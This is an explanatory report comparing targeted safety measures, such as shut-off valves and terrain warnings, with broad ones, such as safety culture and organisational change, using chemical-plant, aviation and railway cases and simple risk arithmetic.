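# Targeted and broad measures for reducing risks from complex technologies

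## What targeted and broad measures are

A chemical plant that handles a poisonous gas can reduce the danger of a leak in two ways. Its engineers can fit a valve that closes the pipe when gas starts to escape. Or its managers can change how they treat an operator who halts production because something looks wrong, so that the next operator does not hesitate. The valve is a *targeted measure*, which is aimed at one identified hazard or failure through a few known causal paths. The change in management is a *broad measure*, which alters general conditions in the plant and so affects many hazards, including the gas leak, through many causal paths. The same choice comes up with aircraft, reactors, hospitals and AI systems, and people who study safety disagree about how much effort each kind of measure deserves.

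Chemical plants offer real examples of both. In November 2019, explosions and fires struck the TPC Group plant in Port Neches, Texas. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, later reviewed accidents in which workers could not shut off leaking equipment from a distance, in *Remote Isolation of Process Equipment* (2024). In its announcement, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases New Study* (2024), the agency concluded that the chemical industry had not fully recognised how critical remote shutoff equipment is to stopping a release quickly, which can help prevent deaths.

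H2Tools (2025), a website on hydrogen safety, gives an example from the management side, taken from a 2018 book on safety culture in the process industries. Operators at a high-risk facility had written authority to start an emergency shutdown without asking anyone. They knew the rule and had trained on it. When a runaway reaction drove up the temperature and pressure, the operator in the control room did not shut the process down. Flammable material escaped, the vapour cloud exploded and people were hurt. According to H2Tools, the operator told investigators that he had not felt comfortable using his authority to stop work. The facility already had the rule, so another rule would have added little. One lesson is that management had failed to support people who used this authority. The United Steelworkers (USW), a North American trade union, wants workers and local unions to have a strong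 part in designing stop-work procedures, and its *Stop Work Authority* (2022) provides a template for one.

The two measures also depend on each other. A valve that an operator closes from the control room works only if he is willing to close it, and the man in the H2Tools case might have hesitated over that button too. An automatic valve doesn't need his decision, but people still have to test it and can switch it off. Safety researchers therefore use the term *sociotechnical system* for people, organisations, rules and machines considered together. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* gives the example of a normally diligent operator who becomes less careful once he believes that a machine is doing part of his job. A new valve could have that effect on whoever used to watch the pressure gauge.

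*Safety culture* means the shared values and practices that determine how an organisation weighs safety against its other goals. It shows in small decisions, such as whether a supervisor postpones a valve test to meet a delivery date. Accident investigators examine it too. *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019), the CSB's report on a November 2014 toxic release in Texas, lists the assessment of process safety culture as one of three key issues.

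### Four contrasts

People often use "broad" and "narrow" to mean several things at once. Wiblin (2015) complained about this in *What is a broad intervention and what is a narrow intervention?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do good most effectively. Wiblin suggested drawing causal diagrams to see which meaning people were using. Four contrasts matter here.

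In this report, a measure is targeted if it reduces a harm through few causal paths and broad if it does so through many. The EA Forum's reference entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* contrasts promoting peace, which could lower the risk of human extinction in countless ways, with distributing bed nets, which saves lives in one way, by keeping mosquitoes off sleepers.

Measures also differ in the number of steps along their path. A measure with few steps is *direct* and one with many is *indirect*. Bed nets are both targeted and direct, since they work once somebody hands them out and a family hangs them up. But a targeted measure can be very indirect. In July 2024 the CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, revise its guidance on emergency valves. The institute published the revision in May 2026, and the CSB closed the matter that July, as recorded in its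 *Board Action Report* (2026). Plant owners still have to buy the valves, fit them and keep them working, so the recommendation serves its one purpose only through many steps. A broad measure can also be direct. Building a plant far from any town protects the townspeople from leaks, fires and explosions in a single step.

Cotton-Barratt, commenting on Wiblin's post, was particularly suspicious of plans that are both indirect and narrow, because one mistaken step makes the whole plan fail. Suppose a plan needs ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success. It succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. A plan with five independent paths, each with only a 30 per cent chance, succeeds by at least one of them about 83 per cent of the time. This comparison depends on the paths being independent, and they may not be. If a new plant manager scraps the reporting system, for example,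 every benefit that relied on it is lost at once.

Wiblin raised two further difficulties. The first is that nobody has a principled way to count steps. As a rule of thumb, he suggested counting only those with less than a 99 per cent chance of happening, but he admitted that even this depends on what one lumps together as a single step. The second is that having many paths does not help if the thing they all pass through turns out to be harmful. For instance, stopping and restarting a chemical process carries its own dangers, so a plant where staff halt work at every small doubt might lose part of what it gained.

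The third contrast is where in the system a measure acts. The *sharp end* is where the accident happens, and the *blunt end* is the management, rules and conditions behind it. The textbook's example is a crowded party where guests keep spilling drinks. Asking the clumsy guests to take more care is a sharp-end measure, while hiring a bigger room or inviting fewer people is a blunt-end measure. Broad measures tend to act at the blunt end. But the industry guidance on valves also acts there and has one narrow aim, while an extra operator on the night shift acts at the sharp end and may catch almost any kind of problem.

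Finally, measures differ in how easy their effects are to measure. Cotton-Barratt thought that direct and narrow measures are typically easier to understand, and concluded that people should hold them to a higher standard of proof because the proof is easier to get. This seems right as a tendency, but there are clear exceptions among both broad and targeted measures. A tobacco tax is broad. It leads some people to quit, others to smoke less and others never to start, and each of these lowers the risk of several diseases. But all these effects come from changes in the number of cigarettes people buy, which governments already count. An emergency cooling system for a kind of reactor accident that has never happened is highly targeted. Engineers can test its pumps and valves, but they can't observe how it would work amid the heat, damage and confusion of the accident itself.

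The placings below are rough judgements, and someone who counted steps differently would move a few of them.

| Measure | Causal paths | Steps | Where it acts | Measuring its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic shut-off valve | few | few | sharp end | fairly easy |
| Backing staff who halt production | many | many | blunt end | hard |
| Industry guidance on emergency valves | few | many | blunt end | moderate |
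| Extra operator on the night shift | many | few | sharp end | hard |
| Tobacco tax | many | several | blunt end | fairly easy |
| Emergency cooling for an accident without precedent | few | few | sharp end | hard in real use |

### The risk equation

A simple formula helps to show what each kind of measure changes. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrowed it from general risk analysis to explain risk to AI researchers:

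Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard here means how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is the extent to which people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them once they do. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the formula to a chemical leak. The plant's owner can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from populated areas, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing.

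They call the equation notional, and the multiplication sign in it only means that the factors interact. Raising any factor raises the risk, and reducing any one of them to zero removes the risk from that hazard, however large the others are. For example, a tank of deadly gas harms nobody if nobody can ever come near it. But halving exposure does not necessarily halve the risk. If half the workforce moves to an office the gas can't reach, the number of people harmed may fall by much more or much less than half, depending on where those workers were before.

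The shut-off valve belongs mainly under hazard, because it limits how much gas gets out. If workers can close it from a distance, it also reduces exposure. Otherwise, someone has to walk up to the leak and close a valve by hand, which can be extremely dangerous or impossible, as The Chemical Engineer explained in *US industry risking lives due to lack of remote isolation equipment*. The change in management affects all three factors. Operators who expect support will stop a process earlier, so fewer leaks begin. They will also clear an area sooner, and they are more likely to report a torn protective suit before anyone has to rely on it.

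A bigger difference appears when one adds up all the hazards of a plant. The textbook splits hazard into probability and severity and sums over every hazardous event *h*:

Risk = Σ P(*h*) × severity(*h*) × exposure(*h*) × vulnerability(*h*)

The valve makes a large change to one term of this sum, while the change in management makes a small change to many. Which reduces risk more depends on how the plant's risk is divided among its hazards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant has twenty hazards, each contributing 5 units of risk, for a total of 100. A valve that cuts the risk from one hazard, the gas leak, by 80 per cent lowers the total to 96. A change in management that cuts the risk from every hazard by 5 per cent lowers it to 95. If the gas leak instead accounts for 40 of the 100 units, the valve removes 32 units and the change in management still removes 5.

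The sum treats the hazards as independent, but bad management tends to make several of them more likely at once. A plant that skips valve tests probably skips fire drills too. The illustration may therefore understate the value of good management by an unknown amount.

A common extension of the formula divides the result by the *ability to cope*, meaning the capacity to recover afterwards. A well-equipped hospital near the plant would add to this ability. If a catastrophe allows no recovery, the divisor approaches zero and the risk grows without limit. This is a notional way of expressing that such an event must not happen even once.

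### Measures in between

Many safety measures fall between the valve and the change in management. Each line of a checklist targets one slip, such as leaving a drain open, but a team that goes through the list aloud may also get used to speaking up, which would help with slips that are not on the list. Trials would be needed to show whether it does. Inspections are broader. An inspector who finds a corroded pipe has dealt with one hazard, and staff may also look after the rest of the plant better because they know she will come back. Liability rules are broader still. A law that makes a company pay for the harm it causes leaves the company to work out which harms to prevent and how. Such a law is narrower if it covers only one kind of damage, or if the company could never pay for the worst accident and so has little reason to worry about it.

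Wiblin noticed that most plans have both narrow and broad parts. Someone lobbying to change education policy must first get a law passed, which is a bottleneck, and many paths open up only after that. The same is true of liability rules. So asking which part of a plan is narrow is often more useful than giving the whole plan a single label.

### Where the question arose

Safety specialists came to the question through an argument about blame. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) contrasted a "person approach", which focuses on the unsafe acts of front-line workers such as nurses and surgeons, with a "system approach", which focuses on their working conditions and the defences around them. *To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000), a report for the US Institute of Medicine, argued that errors mostly come from several factors combining, and that punishing one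 person leaves those factors in place, so the same error is likely to recur. The valve and the change in management both fit the system approach, since neither relies on telling the operator to be more careful. People who agree with Reason can still disagree about which of the two to fund.

Preventive medicine has a related debate. In the 1980s the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished between a *high-risk strategy*, which finds and protects those most likely to fall ill, and a *population strategy*, which modestly lowers everyone's risk. His distinction is about who is protected, so it does not exactly match the one between targeted and broad measures. Adding fluoride to drinking water, for example, is a population strategy, but it is also a targeted measure because it is aimed only at tooth decay.

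The terms owe much to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who was asking how people alive today could improve the very long-term future. One way is to reduce *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), describes a spectrum of attempts to shape the far future, from very targeted ones, such as preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth, to very broad ones, such as better education for talented young people. In a talk that July, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), he framed the choice as one between preparing for specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's capacity to deal with whatever comes. An 80,000 Hours interview, *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*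 (2017), distinguishes changes that matter a great deal in a narrow range of scenarios from those that are useful in many.

Beckstead's definition differs slightly from the one based on causal paths. He defines broad approaches as relying on unforeseeable benefits, and his interest in them goes with doubts about how well anyone can predict distant problems. A plant manager who protects staff when they halt production can foresee some of the benefits quite well, and hopes for others she cannot name. In his thesis, Beckstead left open where on the spectrum the best opportunities lie. He thought no one knew, and he was not aware of anyone seriously investigating the question.

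## The case for specific engineering measures

Engineers who put specific measures first expect people to make mistakes. Operators forget things, get tired and misread dials, and telling them to be careful does little to prevent this. An article in Nuclear Engineering International argues that engineers should accept people as they are and change the equipment or the method of work to leave fewer opportunities for error. It also points out that human error lies behind every accident, since a manager decides what to do, a designer decides how, and an operator does it. The operator is last in this chain and often gets all the blame.

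Holden (2009), in *People or systems?*, observed that most safety theorists now favour a system approach like Reason's, yet the person approach still prevails in safety management. In his subtitle, he writes that to blame is human but the fix is to engineer. Blame can also hide a fault that somebody could have repaired. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on badly designed devices, describes how a machine may mishandle an operator's attempt to correct a slip and then log the wrong entry as the one the operator intended.

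A shutoff valve has several advantages over asking operators to be careful. It stops the gas by closing the pipe, a mechanism engineers understand. They can test the valve on a bench before anyone's life depends on it, and test it again every few months. If gas escapes anyway, investigators can take the valve apart and see whether it stuck. An automatic valve also closes just as fast when the operator is exhausted and a delivery is late.

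Some safety researchers distrust this reasoning. *Safer Systems*, a paper on training and system design, objects to splitting a system into people, machines and the interaction between them, and then fixing each part. It argues that an apparently simple solution to a complex problem will probably fail. The engineers can answer that a complex plant may still have simple accidents, such as gas escaping through a broken pipe, even if the pipe broke for complicated reasons.

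### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank measures in an order called the *hierarchy of controls*. The version in CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has five levels. At the plant with the poisonous gas they might look like this:

1. Elimination: the owner changes the process so that it needs no such gas.
2. Substitution: the owner switches to a less poisonous chemical.
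3. Engineering controls: engineers fit the valve or enclose the pipework.
4. Administrative controls: managers write procedures, train staff and limit the time anyone spends near the tank.
5. Personal protective equipment: workers wear respirators.

The top three come first because they control the hazard without much human interaction. A respirator, by contrast, protects only a worker who puts it on properly every time. An older edition of the guidance, also called *Hierarchy of Controls*, adds that elimination and substitution may be cheap while a process is being designed but can require major changes once the plant is running.

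The hierarchy favours measures that don't depend on anyone's daily decisions, so its order doesn't run from targeted to broad. Getting rid of the gas removes the risk of a leak, a fire or a road accident with the tanker, while a respirator, one of the most targeted measures, ranks last.

The best evidence for the order comes from *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a review of 100 studies covering 120 attempts to prevent such accidents. Sixteen were randomised trials, 30 compared changes in a treated group with changes in an untreated one, and 54 followed a series of measurements over time. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially where workers did not have to decide whether to use them. Training and coaching had smaller effects. The reviewers noticed that the weaker programmes often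 tried to prevent all injuries through one common pathway, such as a safety course, without addressing any particular hazard.

That last remark supports targeted measures fairly directly, but the review has limits. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, the reviewers could not check whether disappointing results had gone unpublished, and their search ended in July 2015. Most workplace injuries are also far more ordinary than a plant explosion, so the ranking may not apply to rare disasters. Dyreborg and colleagues also found that measures aimed at groups or organisations worked better than those aimed at individuals, and that programmes combining several elements had good results, especially when they included engineering. Their findings are therefore stronger evidence against posters and training courses than against good management.

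Organisations can also move down the hierarchy of controls. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), has complained that when train companies change their fleets, they too often replace practicable engineering controls with human intervention.

### Terrain warnings in aircraft

For decades, trained crews flew working aircraft into mountains without realising the ground was near, a type of accident called *controlled flight into terrain*. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain west of Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The aircraft had no ground-proximity warning system, according to AOPA, an American association of pilots and aircraft owners. That same month, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required these systems on large airliners. It later extended the requirement to smaller jets and then to propeller aircraft with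 turbine engines.

The first devices sensed the ground below, so they gave little notice of a steep ridge ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 with a working device struck high ground near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died because the warning came too late. By then engineers had begun to develop a version that combined the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain to warn of ground ahead. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) required this version on turbine aeroplanes with six or more passenger seats and gave owners until March 2005 to comply.

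Trade groups for business and private aviation asked the FAA to consider other remedies, such as pilot education. The FAA agreed that training mattered but thought it could not solve the problem alone. Airline pilots had access to the best training in the world, yet these accidents were still the leading cause of death in commercial aviation worldwide. This argument for targeted measures seems to me hard to answer, because airlines had already tried the broad measure.

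Analysts at a government research centre reviewed old accidents and judged that the new device would have prevented four airline jet crashes between 1986 and 1995 that the existing device would not have. The FAA divided these by the flight hours concerned and got 0.038 accidents per million hours. For turbine propeller airliners the figure was 0.118, based on only two accidents.

The later record was very good. In *SE001*, a report to a joint safety team of government and industry, Potter (2006) stated that no US-registered aeroplane with the new device had suffered such an accident. The trade publication AIN (2008) gave the rate among equipped aircraft as zero, with more than 16,000 fitted worldwide. But these accidents are rare enough that a run without one could be luck. At a rate of 0.038 per million hours, one would expect a single crash in about 26 million hours, so a fleet would have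 to fly roughly 79 million hours without a crash before the chance of doing so by luck fell to 5 per cent. The run ended in July 2010, when an Airblue airliner flew into hills near Islamabad after its crew failed to act on repeated terrain warnings, killing all 152 people on board.

Other things changed in the same years. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, lists newer cockpits, the routine analysis of flight data, and crew resource management, which trains pilots to work together and question one another. An international task force had also been raising awareness of terrain accidents since 1992. *Accident Rates*, published by the manufacturer Airbus, reports that the rate of fatal terrain accidents is 87 per cent lower for third-generation jets than for second-generation ones. It attributes the difference to electronic displays, flight management computers and terrain warnings together,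 so the figure doesn't show how much the warning device contributed on its own.

Potter reported that loss of control had overtaken terrain collisions as the leading cause of death in commercial aviation. Better training and newer cockpits should have reduced both kinds of accident, so the change in their order suggests that something was reducing terrain collisions in particular, which favours the device.

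This kind of attribution is harder in practice than in principle. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a review by the US Congress's audit office, examined an early FAA accident-prevention programme and found that only one of the five teams that had begun work had a measure of whether its interventions were helping.

On the FAA's figures, the rule was good value, with benefits of $1.23 billion for a cost of $345 million. Fitting the device to the largest group of aircraft covered, mainly business jets and turboprops outside the airlines, would cost about $164 million. Preventable accidents involving these aircraft had killed 126 people over ten years. If the device saved that many people in the next ten, each death avoided would cost about $1.3 million, before counting any injuries prevented or aircraft saved.

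### Automatic braking on railways

Train drivers very occasionally miss a red signal, which railway staff call a signal passed at danger. *Automatic train protection* (ATP) monitors a train's speed continuously and applies the brakes if it is going too fast for the track or the signals. By the late 1980s the technology worked, and British Rail meant to install it everywhere.

In March 1995 the British transport minister rejected the plan to install automatic train protection (ATP) because its cost was too high for the safety it would provide. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) puts the cost at £482 million and the safety benefits at £57 million. The minister told Parliament that the accidents ATP would prevent accounted for about 3 per cent of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995). The safety regulator had advised that other investments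 would probably save more lives for the money.

In 1997 a train passed a red signal at Southall in west London and seven people died. The train's older warning system had been out of use. According to the trade magazine Rail Engineer, staff could isolate that system and drive without protection. In 1999 another missed signal led to 31 deaths at Ladbroke Grove. Railway companies then fitted a simpler device, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), across the network, finishing in 2003. TPWS brakes a train that approaches a red signal too fast, though it does not monitor trains continuously.

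*Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) sorts fatal collisions, derailments and overruns by whether automatic train protection (ATP) could have prevented them. Its counts let us compare the years before the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) with the years from the start of its installation.

| Period | Train-km (billions) | Preventable by ATP | Per billion train-km | Other fatal accidents | Per billion train-km |
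|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2001 | 6.75 | 8 | 1.2 | 11 | 1.6 |
| 2002–2019 | 10.01 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |

At the earlier rate, there would have been about twelve preventable accidents in the second period, but there were none. The fall cannot all be credited to TPWS with confidence, because the other accidents, which an automatic brake could not have prevented, also fell by 88 per cent. If preventable accidents had fallen by the same proportion, between one and two would still have been expected, and there would be none by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

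So the British accident record alone cannot show how much TPWS improved safety, because other things were improving too. Signals passed at danger fell by 23 per cent before TPWS arrived, from 771 in 1994/95 to 596 in 1999/2000, according to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*. *Report on improvements in safety in train accidents* (2009) mentions better protection on road bridges and a more systematic approach to risk at level crossings. The regulations that required TPWS also forced companies to withdraw some older carriages.

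According to ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021), a summary of later work by Evans, missed signals caused 40 per cent of the European accidents he studied in the 1990s and 21 per cent in the 2010s. That is a fall of about 60 per cent relative to accidents from all other causes. Evans credits the spread of train protection. General improvements should have reduced the other accidents too, so this is better evidence for the devices than the British figure of zero.

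The table below compares the value for money of the rail systems and the terrain warning. For the railways, the number of deaths avoided is Evans's estimate of the value of prevented casualties divided by the official value of a life, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. The American system, positive train control, does much the same job as ATP.

| Device | Cost | Safety benefit per unit of cost | Cost per death avoided |
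|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning, US | $345 million | 3.6 | about $1.3 million (business aircraft only) |
| ATP, Britain (rejected) | £482 million | 0.12 | about £15 million |
| TPWS, Britain | £550 million | 0.18 | about £12 million |
| Positive train control, US | $13.2 billion | 0.05 | about $168 million |

The years, currencies and methods differ, so only the large gaps mean much, but those gaps are very large. Train drivers already stopped at almost every red signal, so expensive equipment could prevent few deaths. Congress nevertheless ordered positive train control after crashes in 2005 and 2008. Evans describes the reasoning behind such decisions as a feeling that if a device would remove a known risk, somebody must install it. This reasoning leaves out the size of the risk and the cost of the device.

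### New devices and new failures

A device can also cause accidents, or fail to prevent ones that people used to prevent. In Britain, the rate of fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles at level crossings doubled from 7.5 per billion train-kilometres in 1977–81 to 15.0 in 1982–86. Evans suggests that replacing staffed crossings with certain automatic ones may have contributed. A crossing keeper who locks the gates before the train's signal turns green gives more protection than lights that start flashing half a minute before the train arrives, but a keeper costs more and motorists wait longer.

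False alarms are another common failure. One operator told the FAA that his crop-spraying aircraft work within 50 feet of the ground, where a terrain warning would sound continuously. Pilots who hear an alarm all day will learn to ignore it. Potter raised the same concern about helicopters.

Engineers reply that such failures become apparent and can be corrected. The FAA exempted crop-sprayers from its rule and wanted the equipment checked for helicopters before requiring it on them. The rate at British level crossings had fallen to 1.7 by 2017–19. The reply is fair where failures are frequent enough to notice, but people died at the crossings while the evidence accumulated.

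### The arithmetic of layers

Because any device may fail, engineers seldom rely on one. *Defence in depth* means several protective layers, arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant has a gas detector, an automatic valve and an extraction fan, any one of which would prevent harm, and that each fails on 10 per cent of the occasions when it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

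0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Three layers of protection that each fail 10 per cent of the time are together as reliable as one layer that fails 0.1 per cent of the time, provided they fail independently. The three layers are also easier to check, because a few hundred tests will measure a 10 per cent failure rate fairly well, whereas confirming a 0.1 per cent rate takes thousands.

The weak point is the word "independent". All three devices may run on the same power supply. When several layers fail at once for one shared reason, engineers speak of a *common-cause failure*. Suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from power cuts that disable all three. This happens on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of occasions. Each layer still fails for its own reasons on the remaining 9 per cent, and these failures coincide with probability 0.09³, or about 0.07 per cent. The total is

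0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107, or 1.07 per cent.

That is about ten times worse than the simple product, although each layer is as reliable as before. Adding a fourth layer on the same power supply would lower the figure only to 1.01 per cent, while halving the share of failures caused by power cuts would lower it to 0.59 per cent.

Engineers therefore give layers separate power supplies, buy them from different makers and use different physical principles where they can. But they can only guard against shared causes they have thought of. Some shared causes are not physical, such as a management culture that neglects the testing of every layer, and a second power supply does not protect against those.

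### Risk compensation and the next accident

*Risk compensation* is the tendency of people who feel protected to take more risks. It is a familiar worry about seat belts, and a similar case is an operator who becomes less careful because a machine monitors the gauge. If the effect were strong enough, a safety device could fail to save any lives.

It does not seem to be that strong in most workplaces. The studies that Dyreborg and colleagues reviewed mostly counted injuries, so the results already included the effects of any extra carelessness, and engineering controls were still the most effective. On British railways, signals passed at danger rose over the three years to 2023/24, according to *Train operations* from RSSB, the industry's safety body. Drivers growing used to TPWS might explain some of that rise, but so might many other things, and TPWS had been fitted two decades earlier.

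A less direct version of the worry is that if passengers pay for a safety device through higher fares, some may switch to driving, which is more dangerous. Evans and a colleague, Addison, examined this for a system like ATP in Britain and found that the effect on overall safety would be small.

Engineers reply that people take more risks in response to a safety device only when they gain something by it. A motorist with better brakes can drive faster and get home sooner, but an airline pilot gains nothing by flying closer to a mountain, and a train driver gains only a delay from an emergency stop. Risk compensation is therefore a more serious problem for some devices than for others, and designers can often tell in advance which ones.

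The other common complaint is that engineers prepare for the last accident. The railway figures partly support this. ATP could not have prevented 49 of the 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns that Evans listed for 1967–2019. In 2000–2009, level crossings accounted for 39 per cent of accidental deaths on British railways, excluding trespassers, and collisions and derailments for about 8 per cent. Yet the collisions led to a network-wide programme costing half a billion pounds.

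The kinds of accidents that occur in aviation have also changed. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) describes four fatal accidents in 2025, including a January collision between an airliner and a military helicopter that killed 67 people. None of the four, as described, was a controlled flight into terrain.

Engineers see nothing wrong with dealing with one kind of accident and then turning to the next. In aviation, they turned to loss of control after terrain collisions, and the newest jets have computers that stop pilots from pushing the aircraft beyond safe limits. Airbus, which sells such jets, reports no fatal loss-of-control accidents among them in the past decade. The method works well in an industry that can learn from each crash and keep flying. It helps much less with a hazard that has not yet caused an accident, or one whose first accident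 would be too large to learn from.

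## The case for changing culture, organisation and surroundings

People who favour broad measures begin with accidents in which no part broke, because engineers can usually replace or redesign a broken part. One example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. It sent no data on the way down, so investigators had to work out the cause without it. They inferred that when the lander unfolded its legs, the movement set off sensors in the legs that were meant to detect the ground, and that the software treated their signal as a landing and shut down the engines that were slowing the fall.

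In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) calls this a *component interaction accident*. The stray signal was normal for legs of that kind, and the software followed its specification. More reliable parts would not have saved the lander, and a second copy of the software would have shut down the engines too.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, concludes that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified under the conditions they specified, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product every day while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. Sometimes the two properties conflict, as when a stronger tank bursts less often but at a higher pressure, and does more damage.

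The lander needed only a specific remedy, such as software that ignored signals from the legs until the craft was close to the ground, but somebody first had to notice the problem. Engineers expected the legs to produce stray signals, while the people writing the software took a signal to mean that the craft had landed. Better communication between the teams might have saved the lander, and it would have helped with other faults as well.

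### Feedback and pressure

Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, argue that tracing an accident back through a chain of events to a first mistake, as investigators often do, misses how organisations change over the years. They draw loops of cause and effect instead. In one loop, strict oversight reduces accidents. After some years with few accidents, the oversight looks expensive and unnecessary, so managers cut inspections and training. Accidents do not rise at once, which seems to confirm the decision. By the time they do rise, people find it hard to connect them to the cuts.

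Their example is NASA, which set up one of the best safety programmes of its time after a launch-pad fire in 1967. Nearly two decades later, the commission on the Challenger accident found that NASA had reduced some of its safety organisations because it thought routine shuttle flights needed less safety work. NASA then reorganised its safety offices and gave them a more senior head, but Marais and Leveson saw many of the same faults again after the loss of Columbia. This supports their account of complacency, but it also counts against broad measures that only reorganise an agency's offices.

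Feedback can also defeat a safety programme directly. Some employers reward the workers who report the fewest incidents, and workers respond by hiding small ones. Marais and Leveson cite research in which such a scheme made work less safe in the California construction industry. Pilots also responded to incentives. When the FAA promised not to prosecute those who reported near-collisions, reports tripled, and when it withdrew the promise, they fell to about a sixth. The number of near-collisions probably changed much less.

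### Triggers and conditions

If someone removes an accident's trigger but leaves the conditions behind it, something else may set off the next one. Suppose ten of the 100 guests at the crowded party are twice as likely to spill their drinks as the others (these numbers are invented). Making those ten as careful as everyone else would prevent about 9 per cent of spills.

Suppose instead that the host invites only 70 people. If spills happen when two guests bump into each other, they drop by about half, because the number of possible pairs falls from 4,950 to 2,415. Each guest who still comes is 30 per cent less likely to spill, and the host doesn't need to find out who is clumsy. A bigger room would have a similar effect without leaving anyone out.

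*Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) describes a hospital case in which a nurse did not give a patient a medicine before surgery, and the patient came to harm. The nurse had never given it in similar cases and nothing had gone wrong, but this operation was new to the hospital and nobody had told her that it required the medicine. Everyone involved thought that someone else was giving it, the usual handover did not cover it, and the electronic record did not show whose job it was. This happened three times before investigators looked at the whole arrangement. Disciplining the nurse would not have fixed these problems, and another nurse could have made the same omission.

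Marais and Leveson make a similar argument about Bhopal, India, where a gas release from a Union Carbide plant killed at least 2,000 people in December 1984. The Indian government blamed poorly done maintenance. They reply that the plant had been moving towards danger for years, until almost any departure from routine could have led to an accident.

This argument goes too far if it implies that preventing one kind of accident never lowers the total because bad conditions will always cause another kind. In aviation, terrain collisions became rare while the overall accident rate also fell. The argument is most convincing where one condition contributes to many different accidents, as crowding does at the party, and where there are too many triggers to remove one by one.

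### Drift towards the limits

In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered an influential account of how plants become dangerous even though few managers intend it. Everyone looks for ways to work more cheaply and with less effort, so the work gradually moves towards the limits of safe operation. Nobody knows exactly where those limits are. As Leveson explains, people usually find a limit only by crossing it. Most crossings do no harm, so people often don't notice them and conclude that the shortcut is safe.

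Suppose, again using invented numbers, that skipping a valve test carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident. A crew that skips the test 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a serious accident, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. About nine in ten such crews would therefore conclude from experience that the test is a waste of time.

Rasmussen analysed the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized near Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after it sailed with its bow doors open. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge did not suit the ship, so the crew filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. A junior crewman normally closed the doors while the first officer stayed to check. That day, to keep to the schedule, the first officer left for the wheelhouse before the ship cast off, which was also common practice. Different people had chosen the route, designed the ramp and set the timetable, and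 none of them understood the whole situation. A warning light on the bridge could have shown that the doors were open, but the pressure to leave on time would have remained.

Marais and Leveson suggest two defences against drift. An organisation can set its level of oversight by the long-term trend in risk, rather than by how many accidents it has had lately. It can also tie its safety goals to an outside standard, so that people notice when managers lower them.

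### The Boeing 737 MAX, level by level

Leveson describes a sociotechnical system as a series of levels, each of which controls the one below. A regulator controls a manufacturer in the same sense that a pilot controls an aircraft. People at each level set limits for the level below and need feedback to know whether those limits hold. They act on their own understanding of what they control, and that understanding may be wrong. After an accident, the investigator asks why the controls at each level did not prevent it.

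The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how this works. They killed 346 people on board a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The lowest level was the aircraft, whose larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings. Unlike the Mars lander, the aircraft had a faulty part, but MCAS was designed to act on a single sensor.

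At the next level, Boeing expected pilots to recognise an unwanted MCAS command as a familiar fault, in which the stabiliser on the tail keeps moving by itself, and to follow the checklist for it. Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, found that this relied on a second, unwritten assumption that the movement would be continuous. The checklist described continuous movement, but pilots could counter MCAS with a switch, after which it would pause for five seconds before it could start again. Boeing had also not told pilots about MCAS.

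The engineers who assessed the design judged how severe a failure would be partly from assumptions about how the crew would respond, and that severity determined how much protection the design needed. They expected the crew to cope, so a single sensor seemed acceptable. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities, concluded that adding MCAS had invalidated earlier assumptions about crew responses.

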